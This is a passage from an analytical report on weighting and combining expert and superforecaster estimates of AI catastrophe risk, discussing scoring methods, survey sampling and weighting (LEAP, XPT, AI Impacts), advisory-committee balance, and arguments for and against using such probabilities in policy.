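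Superforecasters did at least as well on such tests as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates, but the study didn't include AI experts. If AI experts did worse than superforecasters, weighting the XPT by coherence would lower its average risk estimate. AI experts could reply that knowing how AI works matters more here than solving textbook problems, and the tests can't show which matters more.

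The way an aggregator measures incoherence can also favor one side. The usual measure is the distance from a person's figures to the nearest coherent set. Suppose a skeptic puts extinction from AI at 0.1% and extinction from any cause at 0.05%, while a concerned researcher says 20% and 15%. Both have made the same mistake, since extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. The concerned researcher's mistake is 100 times as large in percentage points, but the skeptic's is larger as a ratio, because 0.1% is double 0.05% and 20% is only a third more than 15%. Weights based on percentage points would favor skeptics because small numbers can't be far apart.

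Repairing incoherent figures raises a similar problem. Simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, but real experts may be incoherent and may skip questions (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*). In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines an epidemiologist who gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic will come in a certain year and a 10% chance that it won't. To make the figures add up to 100%, we could add 20 points to each, which gives 70% and 30%, or scale both up in proportion, which gives 83% and 17%.

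The choice of repair matters even more for small probabilities. If a skeptic gives 0.1% for extinction and 98% for survival, adding equal amounts to both raises the extinction figure about tenfold, to 1.05%, while scaling leaves it at about 0.1%.

### Judgments that repeat

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau suggested that a good judge should at least give similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. Their index divides how much a person's answers vary across different cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated.

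Even trained professionals can give different answers when they see the same case twice. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the chance of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

An aggregator could run the same test by asking experts for the risk in each of 20 possible futures that vary in the speed of AI progress and the strictness of regulation, and repeating a few of them. The index doesn't favor high or low estimates, because dividing all of an expert's answers by 100 leaves it unchanged.

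But a high score shows only that someone follows a rule, which may be a bad one. A doctor who judged heart failure by height alone would distinguish tall patients from short ones and give the same answers a week later. In a study of experienced golfers, the index correlated strongly with putting accuracy. However, golfers see where every putt stops, so they have had years to drop bad habits, and nobody gets that feedback on AI catastrophe.

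A simpler check is to ask the same question in two formats. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about how much smaller this effect would be among experts and superforecasters. An aggregator could find out by asking each expert in both formats, a few weeks apart. If a typical expert's two answers differed by a factor of ten, that difference would be larger than the XPT's eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

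### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people to predict each other's forecasts. The organizer divides accurate forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. The XPT used a version of this for its long-run questions. The basic argument, as Scott Alexander gives it in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to aim for accuracy too.

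This argument has a gap, which Karger and colleagues illustrate with three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, because a forecaster who changed their answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize.

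If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work, and everyone believes that people who do the work reach the same answer, then only the answer reached by doing the work remains stable. Organizers can meet the first condition by recruiting conscientious people. The second condition looks doubtful for AI catastrophe, since the two sides in the adversarial collaboration still disagreed widely after eight weeks of work.

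The method did well in an experiment on short-run questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes awarded by lottery. The matching group was about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

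But the participants were forecasting less than four weeks ahead, with plenty of recent data that everyone could look up. An expert on AI catastrophe may know of an argument that the other group has overlooked, and would then score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This works when the evidence is in an obscure article, but not when the other group has read the argument and rejected it. A concerned researcher who expects a skeptical panel to stay skeptical will score better by giving a low probability, however good the argument is.

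An aggregator can also score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's average. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in a study of 175 forecasters, this closeness correlated at about 0.44 with accuracy on a separate set of questions. It was slightly better at identifying bad forecasters than the best ones. The method works when the group's average is more accurate than most of the group's members. On AI catastrophe, it would give less weight to anyone who disagreed with most of the panel, whether or not the panel was right.

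In their plan for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues call predictions about other forecasters a "silver standard" that should be treated warily and checked against real outcomes where possible. They also warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

### Why the best predictors of others gave lower estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this among the reasons to favor the superforecasters' estimates. People who predict others' views well also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, so perhaps the better forecasters saw less danger.

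If that were the main explanation, we would expect the more accurate forecasters to give lower estimates too, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no sign of this in the resolved questions. Accuracy on those questions is a noisy measure of forecasting skill, but it is more direct than how well someone predicts other people's opinions.

A more likely explanation is that people with low estimates were closer to the rest of the panel. Superforecasters made up more than half of the XPT, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, which would have misled the most worried participants most. On a more worried panel, the skeptics would have made the larger errors. If the median on a panel drawn from AI safety organizations were 15%, and everyone guessed halfway between that and their own estimate, someone at 0.5% would be off by 7.25 points and someone at 20% by 2.5.

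Superforecasters may also have understood the panel better because they had worked in teams with people like themselves in earlier tournaments. They also dropped out of the tournament less often, at a rate of 19% compared with 51% for experts, according to a comment on the institute's announcement.

The institute could separate skill from closeness by scoring how well people predicted others' forecasts on subjects unrelated to danger, such as the price of hydrogen. If the people who scored best also gave low estimates of AI risk, skill would look like a much stronger explanation.

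### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioral economist at MIT, introduced the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that doesn't assume the majority is right. People answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. They earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A related rule, "surprisingly popular," uses the same comparison to choose the group's answer.

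Suppose a panel has to say whether the risk of AI catastrophe exceeds 10%. Thirty percent say yes, but on average the panel expected only 20% to say so. "Yes" is ten points more popular than expected and "no" is ten points less popular, so the rule picks "yes" even though 70% of the panel disagrees. Under the truth serum, if everyone predicted 20%, each person who said yes would earn ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. Each person who said no would earn ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. (People also earn points for accurate predictions.)

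To see why the minority might be right, suppose everyone starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be above or below 10%. If it is above, 30% of experts will find evidence pointing that way, but even if it is below, 10% will find misleading evidence of the same kind.

An expert who has found the evidence will be 75% sure that the risk is above 10%, and will expect 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25% of the panel to say yes. An expert who hasn't found it will be about 44% sure, will say no, and will expect about 19% to say yes. The results are:

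| True risk | Panel saying yes | Average prediction | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30% | 20.6% | Yes |
| Below 10% | 10% | 19.4% | No |

Everyone's prediction is a mixture of 10% and 30%, so it falls between them, and the correct answer is always more popular than expected. The rule works especially well when the obvious answer is wrong. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong.

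This reasoning assumes that people answer honestly, start from the same opinions, and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. It also assumes they agree on how common that evidence would be in each case. But skeptics and concerned researchers have mostly seen the same evidence and started from different opinions.

Suppose nobody has any private evidence, and the 30% who say yes were already more inclined to expect catastrophe. They mix mainly with each other and predict that 34% of the panel will say yes, while the other 70% predict 14%. The average prediction is 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%, which is below the actual 30%, so the rule picks "yes" again, although this time the votes contain no information about AI.

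Now suppose that news coverage of AI danger leads the skeptics to predict 30% instead of 14%. The average prediction rises to 31.2%, which changes the rule's answer to "no." Nobody has changed their mind about the risk, but the skeptics now think concern is more widespread.

Jens Witkowski and David Parkes developed a version of the truth serum for small groups whose members don't share the same starting beliefs. It is meant to reward honesty, but honest people with different starting beliefs can still disagree about AI.

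### Stating the other side's case

People who can't explain why anyone disagrees with them probably haven't thought much about the objections. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check this, called the ideological Turing test. Applied to AI, a skeptic would write an argument for concern about catastrophe, and concerned researchers would try to tell it apart from arguments by people who believe it. Concerned researchers would also write as skeptics, with skeptics judging. Because each side judges imitations of its own view, neither has to accept the other's idea of a good argument.

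The test may still favor one side. The main skeptical argument, that the world usually changes slowly, can be made without special vocabulary. A convincing case for concern may need terms such as instrumental convergence, which most experts in Field's survey didn't know. Among ordinary AI researchers, the test would therefore probably remove more skeptics than concerned researchers. This would be fair if those skeptics didn't understand the argument, but less fair if they had only failed to copy its style.

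The test may not distinguish between people who have studied both sides. In the adversarial collaboration, each group could summarize the other's main arguments. Small differences in scores would also mean little, because a judge who couldn't tell real arguments from imitations would get between 6 and 14 out of 20 right about 96% of the time.

Passing is a sign that an expert understands both sides, but the expert may still not know which is right. A good lawyer, for example, can argue for the prosecution or the defense without knowing who committed the crime.

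### Questions that a later panel decides

Forecasts on a question with no clear answer can also be scored against a panel's later opinion. In 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what share of its panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow."

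The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute had corrected the report by early December 2025.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid." Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid," and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, even though only the second sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid."

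Even with the right wording, the result depends on who is on the panel in 2030. Suppose 80% of the people who take AI most seriously would call a certain amount of progress "rapid," compared with 20% of everyone else. If the panel is evenly divided between these groups, 50% will choose "rapid." If enough of the others lose interest and leave that the first group is three-quarters of the panel, 65% will choose it. People already disagreed in this way in 2025, when some thought the slow scenario had arrived and others thought it described something close to human-level AI.

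A panel in 2030 will at least know more than anyone does now, and knowing that it will give a verdict gives people a reason to take the question seriously. Skeptics and concerned researchers could also choose its members together in advance. That may be difficult, because each group in the adversarial collaboration said it would change its estimates most if people like its own members changed their minds. If each side trusts only its own people to decide the question, the two sides will have the same trouble agreeing on a panel as they have agreeing on which experts to trust now.

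### Whether a test can be both neutral and informative

Tests of coherence and repetition come closest to being both. Someone whose figures contradict each other, or change tenfold when the question's format changes, is a less reliable source whatever the true risk is, and both sides can accept this in advance. But these tests mostly detect carelessness and poor skill with probability, so they probably can't explain why careful people on the two sides disagree. Even if superforecasters did better on them and received 60% of the weight, the XPT's average forecast for AI extinction would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

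Good evidence supports tests that use experts' predictions of each other's answers for questions about the next month, where people share most of their information and can expect careful work to lead to similar answers. For AI catastrophe, these tests favor experts who think most like the panel, or who hold a view that is more common than the panel expected. Before using the scores to set weights, an aggregator should repeat the test on a panel with the opposite balance of skeptics and concerned researchers. If different people score highest, the scores reflect the panel's makeup and shouldn't affect anyone's weight.

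## Selecting experts by profession and affiliation

Opinion pollsters decide whose opinions they want, draw a sample and report the answers, without first testing anyone's judgment. An aggregator could do the same with experts by defining them by an occupation or an achievement, such as publishing at a leading AI conference, and giving equal weight to everyone who replies. Supporters of this approach can argue that it is fair because it selects people without considering their views. The aggregator can publish the definition before anyone gives an estimate, outsiders can check it, and nobody has to decide whether a skeptic is ignorant or a concerned researcher is biased.

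A sampling frame is the list from which a pollster draws a sample. A poll can mislead because its frame leaves out people who belong in it, or because the people who reply differ from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. Weighting can reduce non-response bias if the pollster knows something about the people who didn't reply, but it can't correct for people missing from the frame, because the pollster never asked them anything.

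### How LEAP built its panel

LEAP, the panel that was asked about the Millennium problems, aims to survey the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. Murphy and colleagues drew them mainly from four communities:

- computer scientists, including the most-cited authors on AI and the lead authors of top-rated papers at two leading conferences
- economists, including the most-cited authors on technology and growth and the members of a standing panel of prominent American economists
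- people in industry who had contributed to leading AI models or held technical jobs at AI companies with at least $500 million in funding
- policy researchers, usually five chosen at random from each of 62 think tanks or groups within them

LEAP also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, so views played a small part in recruitment, as a way to widen the range of opinion. Recommended people had to fit one of the other categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates).

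About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people in the expanded frame took part, with rates of 11% among policy researchers and 3.5% among people in industry. To correct for uneven response, LEAP uses raking, a standard polling method that adjusts respondents' weights until the weighted share with each chosen trait matches the known share in the frame. Suppose 28% of respondents have some trait but only 14% of the frame does. The first step halves the weight of people with the trait and multiplies everyone else's by about 1.19. That may upset the balance on another trait, such as age, so the analyst adjusts for age next, then returns to the first trait, and repeats the cycle until all the traits roughly match the frame.

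LEAP rakes on experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI lab and affiliation with effective altruism. The largest corrections in its first survey were for the last two:

| | Frame | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
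| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |

LEAP also gives each of the four communities a quarter of the weight. Weighting them by number of invitations would have given industry 36% and policy 16%. Nothing about the experts makes either division correct.

### Correcting for a trait close to the opinion

LEAP counts people as affiliated with effective altruism if they endorse or identify with the movement, if they have ever had funding ties to it directly or through an employer, or if "their work focuses on EA, AI safety, global catastrophic risks, or existential risks." Murphy and colleagues chose this broad test to get an upper bound on affiliation, and it tags 14.3% of the frame.

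A researcher with no connection to effective altruism can therefore count as affiliated just by working on AI safety. Many people enter that field because they are already worried, so the tag partly measures opinion. If people with the tag give higher risk estimates than everyone else, as they probably do, giving them less weight will lower the average estimate.

The correction can still be view-neutral. It gives affiliated experts roughly the influence they would have had if everyone in the frame had been equally willing to reply, without assuming that they are unreliable. If they had been less willing to reply than others, the same rule would have raised their weight. A skeptic and a concerned researcher who both accepted the frame could accept the rule before seeing any estimates.

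But the 14.3% target came from decisions about whom to include in the frame. If LEAP had treated AI safety as a fifth community with a fifth of the weight, and the other four had kept their present makeup, affiliated people would have received about 31% of the total weight. They made up 28% of the actual respondents, so LEAP would have had to raise their weight instead of halving it. Whether safety researchers should have their own community depends on whether their field is a real body of expertise, which skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about.

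LEAP also has no matching tag for people committed to the opposite view, such as researchers who have publicly dismissed the risk of extinction. If they tend to ignore surveys about AI's future, correcting for effective altruism won't make up for their missing responses. It also won't help if worried people reply more often than others among those with no ties to the movement. An aggregator could look for public statements on both sides before sending invitations and rake on those, but that would mean openly using people's views to weight the sample.

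The weighting had little effect on LEAP's first three surveys. The expert median hardly changed on half the questions or more, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. One reason is that LEAP mostly reports medians, which this kind of correction doesn't change much. Even if every affiliated expert had given a forecast above the median, reducing their share from 28% to 14.3% would have moved the median only to what had been the 42nd percentile.

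Those surveys covered topics such as electricity use and mathematics benchmarks, and LEAP didn't include questions about catastrophe until later. Affiliated experts probably differ more from the rest on catastrophe, especially in their average estimates. If affiliated experts averaged 20% and the rest averaged 4%, the same correction would lower the mean from 8.5% to 6.3%.

### LEAP's estimates of catastrophe

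LEAP put the question to its panel in May and June 2026. It used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked about catastrophes caused by AI in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

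| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's 10% and the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT don't show that experts have become slightly less worried, because the XPT's figure was an overall probability and each of LEAP's figures assumes a particular scenario. For example, an expert who gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and put the risk in them at 2%, 5% and 10%, would have an overall estimate of 0.6% + 2.5% + 2% = 5.1%. An expert with the same three risk figures who gave the scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would have an overall estimate of 3.7%. LEAP's early forecasts about these scenarios can't supply the missing probabilities, because they were predictions of how the panel would vote in 2030. The two groups of experts also differ, since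 the XPT's figure came from AI specialists, while economists receive a quarter of the weight in LEAP.

Which group gives the highest probability of harm also depends on the question, and superforecasters are not always the most optimistic. The median superforecaster in LEAP gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

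A panel can look much more alarmed when its survey uses a less severe definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. The survey counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as catastrophic, while LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths.

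### A simpler frame and its critics

AI Impacts used a sampling frame that required fewer decisions. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They wrote to about 20,000 people, received answers from 2,778, and counted each respondent equally, whether a student with one paper or a famous professor.

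The survey invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 15%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who replied gave higher risk estimates. Correcting for their lower response rate would have raised the survey's overall risk estimate, so non-response doesn't always bias estimates upward.

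Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that advances in AI would ever cause it, and also 5% for the chance that they would cause it within 100 years. The median was 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

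The difference is smaller than it looks from the medians. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the question about control, 51% did. An aggregator comparing two professions by their medians could easily mistake a difference this small for a doubling of concern.

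Critics objected to both the questions and the choice of whom to survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He had read them and declined to take part, an example of how views can affect who responds. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that the six venues didn't include the leading conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts replies that few people leave after seeing the questions, and that about 95% of those who answer any question reach the end.

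O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make the more basic objection that the survey treated AI researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their own survey asked researchers with papers in an online archive what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control.

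These results don't contradict the 5% median, because a person can think AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. The newer survey also doesn't have a clear advantage in coverage. Its reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started it, but the 4,260 responses analyzed amount to only 4.3% of the people invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues are right that publishing at an AI conference doesn't make someone a good judge of the distant future. Grace and colleagues agree, and describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill. In a defense published in October 2025, before this criticism appeared, AI Impacts gave two reasons to listen to them anyway. First, the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Second, policymakers have to act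 on guesses about the future, and guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than a few officials' unstated assumptions.

The first reason is very strong, because a survey of AI researchers is the right way to find out what they think, whether or not their estimates are accurate. The second reason requires the estimates to have some accuracy, at least compared with the alternatives, and the survey can't provide evidence of that. An aggregator can therefore cite the 5% with much more confidence as a measure of the profession's views than as an estimate of the risk.

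### What each profession is supposed to know

Choosing a profession as the relevant experts means taking a position on what kind of question AI catastrophe is.

| Experts chosen from | The question is mainly about |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | what future AI systems will be able to do |
| AI safety | whether people can control systems more capable than they are |
| Economics | how quickly businesses adopt AI and how society adjusts |
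| Policy | whether governments and companies respond in time |
| Forecasting | how often the disasters people predict actually happen |

Each answer is sensible if the view of the risk behind it is right. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades will want to hear from economists, who have studied earlier technologies, but their experience will seem much less relevant to someone who fears that a single system could escape control before most businesses have adopted it. O'Donovan and colleagues also rely on a theory of who knows what, citing sociological evidence that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

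Mixing professions, as LEAP does, reduces the damage if one of these views is wrong. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between LEAP's four communities in its first three surveys, so the choice among them mattered little there. But those surveys were mostly about the progress and use of AI, and the adversarial collaboration showed that people can agree on that and still differ greatly over catastrophe.

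An aggregator could also split the question among professions instead of picking one. Suppose machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI far surpassing people this century at 80%, safety researchers put the chance of losing control of it at 20%, and policy researchers put the chance that nobody stops it before it causes a catastrophe at 50%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8%. Now suppose a skeptic says the real experts on control are the engineers who run today's systems, and that they put the chance at 1%. The combined estimate falls to 0.4%. Splitting the question can help assign the easier parts, but the aggregator and the skeptic would still disagree about who should estimate the chance of losing control, which is the most important part.

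Profession also matters for questions that LEAP's own panel will settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Before agreeing, a panel with more economists might want to see the effects in company accounts, rather than accept the test results that might satisfy a panel with more computer scientists.

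### Giving each point of view a seat

American law requires federal agencies to balance advisers' views rather than ignore them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that a committee advising the federal government, if it has at least one member from outside the government, must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. Under this rule, agencies should plan for disagreement, and the General Services Administration's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011) explains how to write a plan for achieving balance.

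The law doesn't specify which views count or how many seats each should get, so many judges have thought it too vague to enforce or have left the matter almost entirely to the agencies. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, one appeals court judge argued that courts could enforce it even though it "falls short of mathematical precision."

A judge may instead look at whether a committee is unfairly tilted toward one side, as a recent case shows. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed new ones. Medical organizations sued, and in January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found it plausible that the new committee was unfairly tilted toward vaccine skeptics, according to Fierce Pharma's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP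 changes to move forward*. In March, Murphy suspended 13 appointments and all the new committee's votes. The government appealed.

The complaint was about views, but the March ruling relied heavily on expertise. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) reports that only six of the 15 members appeared to the judge to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Relying on expertise makes sense, since hardly anyone thinks a balanced vaccine committee needs as many opponents of vaccines as supporters. But someone then has to decide what expertise the subject requires before counting viewpoints, which is fairly easy for vaccines and much harder for AI catastrophe.

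Suppose a committee gives equal seats to skeptics who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned researchers who put it at 20%. Its average is about 10%. A skeptic could object that there are two skeptical views, one that AI will never become very capable and another that it will but people will control it. With equal seats for all three views, the average falls to 6.7%. Concerned researchers could raise it again by dividing their own side in the same way. A balance rule is better suited to a committee that has to hear every serious argument than to one that has to produce an average, because an extra member who repeats a colleague's argument can shift the average but adds less to the discussion than one with a new argument.

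### Asking experts to speak for their field

Engineers who build nuclear plants need to know the chance of earthquakes stronger than any in the local records, and seismologists disagree about it. In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States produced very different estimates, partly because one outlying expert strongly affected one study's average. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, sponsored by American government agencies and the electricity industry, proposed a different role for experts.

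Under its most elaborate procedure, the experts on a panel evaluate everyone's models rather than only defending their own. They question the people who advocate each model, and they describe the range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend and how much support each deserves. Separate reviewers check whether the panel has missed a serious view. The organizers aim for discussions thorough enough to justify giving every panelist equal weight.

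For AI, a skeptic on such a panel who personally put the risk at 0.1% might judge both 0.1% and 20% defensible and give the lower figure four-fifths of the weight. The skeptic would then report an average of about 4%. A concerned researcher who personally put the risk at 20% and reversed those weights would report about 16%. Their reports would differ by a factor of four instead of 200, and each would have had to say how much credit the other side's view deserved. But the average of the two reports would still be about 10%, the same as if they had reported their own estimates, so the procedure would mainly change how much disagreement the panel showed.

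The method also needs a recognizable field whose members share an idea of which views are defensible. Seismologists have fault maps, earthquake records and well-tested physics, which rule out many models. An AI panel would first have to decide whether its field was machine learning, AI safety or something wider. A panel representing conference authors might center its range near 5%, while one representing safety researchers would probably choose a higher figure. Panelists who had studied both sides might well agree that 0.1% and 20% belonged in the range, but they would have no comparable records to help them decide how much support each figure deserved.

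## Reporting estimates under several weightings, or none

An aggregator who can't show that one set of weights is right could instead show readers how the estimate changes with the weights. They could publish the average under each reasonably defensible weighting or report a range instead of a single figure. Or they could give no probability.

### A table of weightings

Suppose skeptics put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, concerned researchers put it at 20%, and a government would adopt a costly safety measure only if the chance were at least 5%. Each percentage point of weight that moves to the concerned researchers raises the average by 0.19 points:

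| Weight on concerned researchers | Average | Adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | No |
| 20% | 4.8% | No |
| **About 21%** | **5%** | **Threshold** |
| 30% | 6.7% | Yes |
| 50% | 10.5% | Yes |
| 70% | 14.3% | Yes |
| 90% | 18.1% | Yes |

The average reaches 5% when the concerned researchers have 4/19 of the weight, or about 21%. Two people who would give them 40% and 80% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the government would adopt the measure in either case. If the measure were cheap enough for the government to adopt at a risk of 0.5%, the choice of weights wouldn't affect the decision. Clancy's study also let readers choose their own weights, by giving separate results for the specialists' and the generalists' risk estimates.

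The table also depends on the averaging method. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same evidence and reached different conclusions. With only two possible outcomes, this means averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds, which lets very low estimates pull the result down further. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives 4.8% instead of 10.5%, and it reaches 5% only when the concerned researchers have 51% of the weight. An aggregator who varied only the weights would hide the choice of method, which matters just as much.

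### Ranges of probabilities

In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's opinion can be a set of probabilities. The aggregator could say that the chance of catastrophe lies between 1% and 20%, without treating any figure in that range as better than the others.

The usual way to make decisions is to compare expected losses, but this requires a single probability. A cautious alternative, maximin expected value, compares each option's worst expected result under any probability in the set and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose the safety measure adds a certain loss of 1 unit but prevents a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 20, so it is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. The expected loss is between 0.2 and 4 units without the measure and always 1 with it. The worst cases are therefore 4 and 1, so the rule selects the measure.

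The rule would have given the same answer if the concerned researchers had received all the weight, because only their estimate determined the worst case. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Here it allows the government either to adopt the measure or to reject it, and doesn't choose between the two.

A range does show how much evidence would settle whether the risk is above 5%. Suppose both sides agree on how strongly a new finding bears on the risk. Even the skeptics' 1% would rise above 5% after a finding a little over five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, and the concerned researchers' 20% would fall below 5% after a finding about five times as likely in a safe world.

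### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should not act on estimates of extinction risk from AI without seeing the evidence behind them. They compare these estimates to two people announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would act on without evidence. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no close precedents and no reliable model, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses.

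They also argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate for a very rare event is accurate. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster's estimate for a one-in-a-million risk would be 10,000 times too high. Yet each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still hundreds of times as many as the XPT included.

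Their most convincing point is about legitimacy. A company can act on a hunch, but a government that restricts people owes them reasons. If it stopped developers from releasing AI models openly, it would have to explain why to everyone who benefits from those models, and a percentage alone would not be an adequate explanation, even if it were accurate.

People also interpret the same percentage differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower.

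They restated their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and added that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk itself. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligent system, but it could also concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit and recover from harms that nobody can predict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central.

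*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and support forecasting AI's performance on tests and its economic effects. But nobody can check the accuracy of forecasts about catastrophe in time to use the results.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

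Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Imagine you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your "Belief" that you will roll a star is 1/6. All three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two represents your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, you will say the probability is 1/3, which doesn't show how little you know.

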